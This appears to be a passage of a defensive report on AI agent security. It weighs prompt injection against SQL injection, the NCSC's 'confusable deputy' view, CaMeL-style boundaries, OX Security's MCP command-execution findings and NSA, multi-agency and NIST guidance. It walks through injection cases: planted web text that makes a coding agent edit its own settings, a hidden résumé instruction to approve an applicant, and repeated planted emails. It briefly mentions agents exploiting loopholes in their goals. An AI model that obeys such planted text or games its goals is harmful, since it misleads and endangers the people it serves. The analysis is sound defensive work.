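den.dev's *Old Security Rakes In New MCP Yards*, a blog post by an engineer who was working on MCP's authorization rules, argues that the risks of MCP servers are old ones under a new name. A local MCP server is a program that someone downloaded, and a remote one is an online service that someone logged in to. A malicious program on a user's computer doesn't need prompt injection to steal files, because it can read them directly. The engineer's advice is just as familiar: install software from trusted sources, run unknown programs in a sandbox, and ask why a tool that summarizes PDFs wants access to a whole mailbox.

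In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six government agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US call AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" and advise organizations to manage agents within their existing security programs. Microsoft recommends treating agents as privileged applications, each with its own identity, limited permissions and continuous oversight.

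The incidents largely support this view. Planted text played no part in the LiteLLM, Drift or PocketOS incidents. At Cline, a planted issue title probably started the attack, but the attacker also relied on excess access.

### Why SQL injection has a firm fix

The main argument against seeing agent security as ordinary information security comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In December 2025, David C, one of its technical directors, warned web developers in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* against treating the two attacks as variants of one problem. He thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

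LangGraph had an SQL injection flaw because its code put outside text directly into a query. If a web page that looks up orders by email address has the same flaw, a customer can type a quotation mark to end the address early, then add a condition that returns everyone's orders.

With a parameterized query, the program handles the request in two steps:

1. It sends the database a query with a placeholder where the email address belongs. The database works out the query's structure, which is to search one table and compare one field.
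2. It sends the customer's text separately. The database compares this text with the stored addresses and never reads it as part of the query.

The malicious text now matches no address, so the database returns nothing. This works for any text a customer could type, so the developers don't have to recognize attacks. Only table and field names still need a separate check, like the one in LangGraph's patch.

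A language model has no such first step. Developers usually send their instructions and an email in separately labeled messages, which resembles a parameterized query. The software that runs the model then joins these messages into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from all of them. The labels affect the prediction only because the model learned during training to give them weight.

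David C describes three ways to strengthen this learned separation: detecting attacks, training models to prioritize the developers' instructions, and marking outside content more clearly. These methods can make attacks less likely to work, but none offers the guarantee of a parameterized query. Filters that block known phrases are especially weak, because an attacker can always reword the request.

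A low success rate gives limited protection when attackers can keep trying. If each planted email had a one in 1,000 chance of fooling the support assistant, an attacker who sent 1,000 of them would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learned from the failures would do better. But repeated attempts leave traces, and David C recommends logging failed tool calls because they may reveal an attack before it works.

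### Building the boundary outside the model

Developers can build a firm boundary in the software around the model, even though they can't parameterize a prompt. David C cites the research behind CaMeL, a design that keeps outside text away from the model that plans the actions. In 2026, the web-browsing agent SPIDES, described earlier, blocked every attack in its tests with a similar design.

This boundary sacrifices more functionality than a parameterized query does. Developers lose nothing by preventing a database from running commands found in a customer's email address. But people want agents to act on requests in emails, which is partly why agents completed fewer tasks with CaMeL in the tests described earlier.

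Neither kind of boundary stops a false statement, such as a dishonest refund claim. But a database only stores the claim, while an agent may have to judge and act on it.

David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's compiler, the original confused deputy, could be fixed cleanly by opening the output file with the user's rights instead of its own. But a model that reads several people's text in one context can't reliably tell whose request it is carrying out. David C suggests a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, it should have only that person's privileges. Restricting the support assistant to the sender's orders, as suggested earlier, follows this rule.

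The rule doesn't help when the attacker wants to influence the model's judgment. In another of David C's examples, a recruiter uses a model to score job applications, and a candidate's résumé contains a hidden instruction to approve the application. The model needs no special privileges to give a high score. The recruiter could have a person check the scores, but that removes much of the benefit of using a model. David C advises against using language models at all if a company can't accept the remaining risk.

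The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) also warns of "novel and systemic risks" that established defenses don't adequately address, though it calls authentication, authorization and input validation necessary. But many of its examples are old problems, such as missing login checks and unsafe deserialization. In one, GitHub's MCP server had such broad permissions that a malicious tool could copy private code into a public repository. Narrower permissions would have prevented this.

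The NSA's example of inconsistent behavior is less familiar. One AI travel agent might connect a request to an earlier email about vacation plans, while another treats the same request as new. An attacker can exploit this by planting misleading context. The inconsistency also makes testing less reliable, because an agent that handles a request safely once may handle it differently the next time. Singh and colleagues note that earlier surveys of web security generally assumed predictable processing and clear trust boundaries, and they list hostile instructions in ordinary language among the unsolved problems.

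### Who should make a dangerous feature safe?

Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but by David C's account attacks peaked around 2010, and better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. A good fix therefore helps most when developers' tools make it the easy choice. Makers of agent software and some security researchers disagree about how much the makers are responsible for making secure choices easy.

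One such dispute concerns local MCP servers. An agent's client starts a local server by running a command from its settings, such as one that tells Python to run a file. MCP's development kits pass that command to the operating system. This is safe when the user or developer wrote the settings, but some applications let other people supply them, and those people can run any program on the application's machine. The command doesn't have to start an MCP server. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* explains that the kit runs the command first and reports an error afterwards if no server responds.

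OX Security used this to run commands on six live platforms and asked Anthropic to change the kits. Anthropic declined, replying that the behavior was a secure default and "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" (stdio is the direct channel between a client and a local server). The source for that reply is flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that sides with OX and promotes its author's security product. LangChain answered that application authors must check untrusted input. Anthropic later warned developers in MCP's documentation to use stdio servers with caution.

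Anthropic no longer owns MCP, having donated it to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed*. The project's current position is similar. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* reasons that a malicious local server can already run code because the client has started it, and that anyone who wants to restrict a server must isolate it. OpenAI gave NVIDIA a similar answer about the library that rewrote an agent's instructions. The reasoning is sound when the user chose the program, but in OX's cases an outsider chose it:

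| Product | How an outsider could choose the command | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Langflow | Anyone who could reach the server could get a session token and change the settings | Requiring a login |
| Letta | A logged-in user could alter a request to select a local server, which the web page didn't offer | Rejecting that option on the server |
| Windsurf | Planted web text could make the coding agent edit its own settings | Asking the user before starting a new server |
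| Flowise | A user could give an approved program an option that made it run other commands | Approving only complete commands, including their options |

The makers of all four products could have prevented these attacks without any change to MCP, which supports Anthropic's position. But OX Security made more than 30 separate reports about the same basic mistake. *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* lists ten affected products and marks only three as patched. A change in the kits could have protected many products at once.

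OX's estimate of up to 200,000 vulnerable installations is less convincing. OX found about 7,000 servers reachable from the internet, but a stranger may not be able to change their settings. The 150 million downloads also include repeated installations.

OX proposed several changes, including adding a list of approved programs to the kits. Flowise's developers had already tried such a list, and OX got around it in one step. OX concludes that application makers can't solve the problem with their own filters, but a list in the kits could fail in the same way. Many legitimate MCP servers need general-purpose programs such as Python, which can run almost anything when given the right options. OX also suggests having users choose from complete commands prepared by the developer. This is safer and suits a web application, but not a desktop program whose users want to add new servers.

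The simplest proposal is a setting, clearly labeled as unsafe, that developers must turn on before the kit accepts arbitrary commands. The setting wouldn't block an attack once it was on, but it would warn developers and make the risky code easy to find. Many desktop programs would probably need it, so some developers would copy it without thinking. Even so, a warning that every developer would see seems worth one extra line of code.

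LangChain took more responsibility for the deserialization flaw described earlier and made its loader's defaults safer. Even a careful developer could have missed that flaw, but a developer who passes a visitor's text to a function that runs commands is more likely to notice the problem.

Maintainers should therefore change a default when developers can't easily see the risk, or when few of them need the dangerous behavior. The company that deploys an agent has to manage the risks that depend on facts only it knows, such as who can reach the server and what data the agent handles. MCP's specification leaves even more to others, stating that the protocol can't enforce consent or tool safety, according to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*. The NSA wants both better implementations and a clearer specification. Isolating local servers is also on the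 agenda of the project's security group, according to Model Context Protocol.

### What public bodies ask of operators

The six agencies released their guidance on May 1 (CISA, 2026). Its strictest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. Taken literally, this would rule out the support assistant, which reads customers' addresses. The agencies also suggest considering whether simpler automation would do the job, or whether the task is needed at all.

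Much of the remaining advice comes from earlier standards, including zero trust, in which systems check every request, even those from inside the company's network. The agencies list many of these older controls as prerequisites for using agents.

| Area | Taken over from earlier practice | New or adapted for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Least privilege and credentials that expire | A separate cryptographic identity for each agent, which can't change its own privileges |
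| Outside components | Approved versions and a list of each product's components | Tool descriptions without persuasive language |
| Human approval | Review of high-impact actions | Designers or operators, not the agent, decide when approval is necessary |
| Testing | Simulated attacks and practice responses to incidents | Tests for agents that exploit loopholes in their goals |
| Operation | Logging, rate limits and ways to undo changes | Independence that increases in stages, and checks that the agent's goals haven't drifted |

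In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company with an agent that handles support tickets adds an outside scheduling component and gives it broad access. The system checks that access only at startup, so the agent keeps relying on the old approval after an attacker takes over the component. The attacker can then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions at every call and separating the agents would limit this attack, and neither control depends on how the model interprets text.

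The newer recommendations have less evidence behind them. The agencies acknowledge that standards are immature and that small changes in wording can alter the results of agent security tests. They also recommend filters for prompt injection. These are useful as one layer of protection, but David C warns that they can't stop every attack.

In its separate advice on MCP, the NSA recommends choosing servers that are still maintained, reviewing their code strictly and running them locally where possible. It also suggests using sandboxes.

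The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is adapting its existing catalog of security controls, SP 800-53, for AI systems. In August 2025, it proposed "overlays", which select and adjust controls for a particular kind of system. The proposal describes AI risks as distinct from those of traditional software but builds on familiar controls, according to Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025).

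NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (January 2026) puts the volume on agents last in a series of five, with final versions of all volumes due in 2027. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST also has a separate initiative to promote industry standards for agents and research on their security and identity.

All of this guidance is advice, although US federal agencies must use SP 800-53 for their own systems. NIST lets organizations adopt as many or as few of the overlays' suggestions as they find relevant. Binding duties come from laws and contracts. *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, points to the EU AI Act and to procurement requirements for companies that sell to the US government. A company's duties under the Act depend on its role and on how it uses the system. The EU's older data protection rules also require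 companies to secure personal data, whether an employee or an agent handles it.

Voluntary guidance can still have legal consequences, because a regulator or court may compare a company's precautions with it after a breach. Crowell & Moring advises companies to keep records of how they reduced the risks. For the support assistant, those records should explain why the company let an agent handle customers' addresses even though six government agencies advised against using agents for sensitive tasks.
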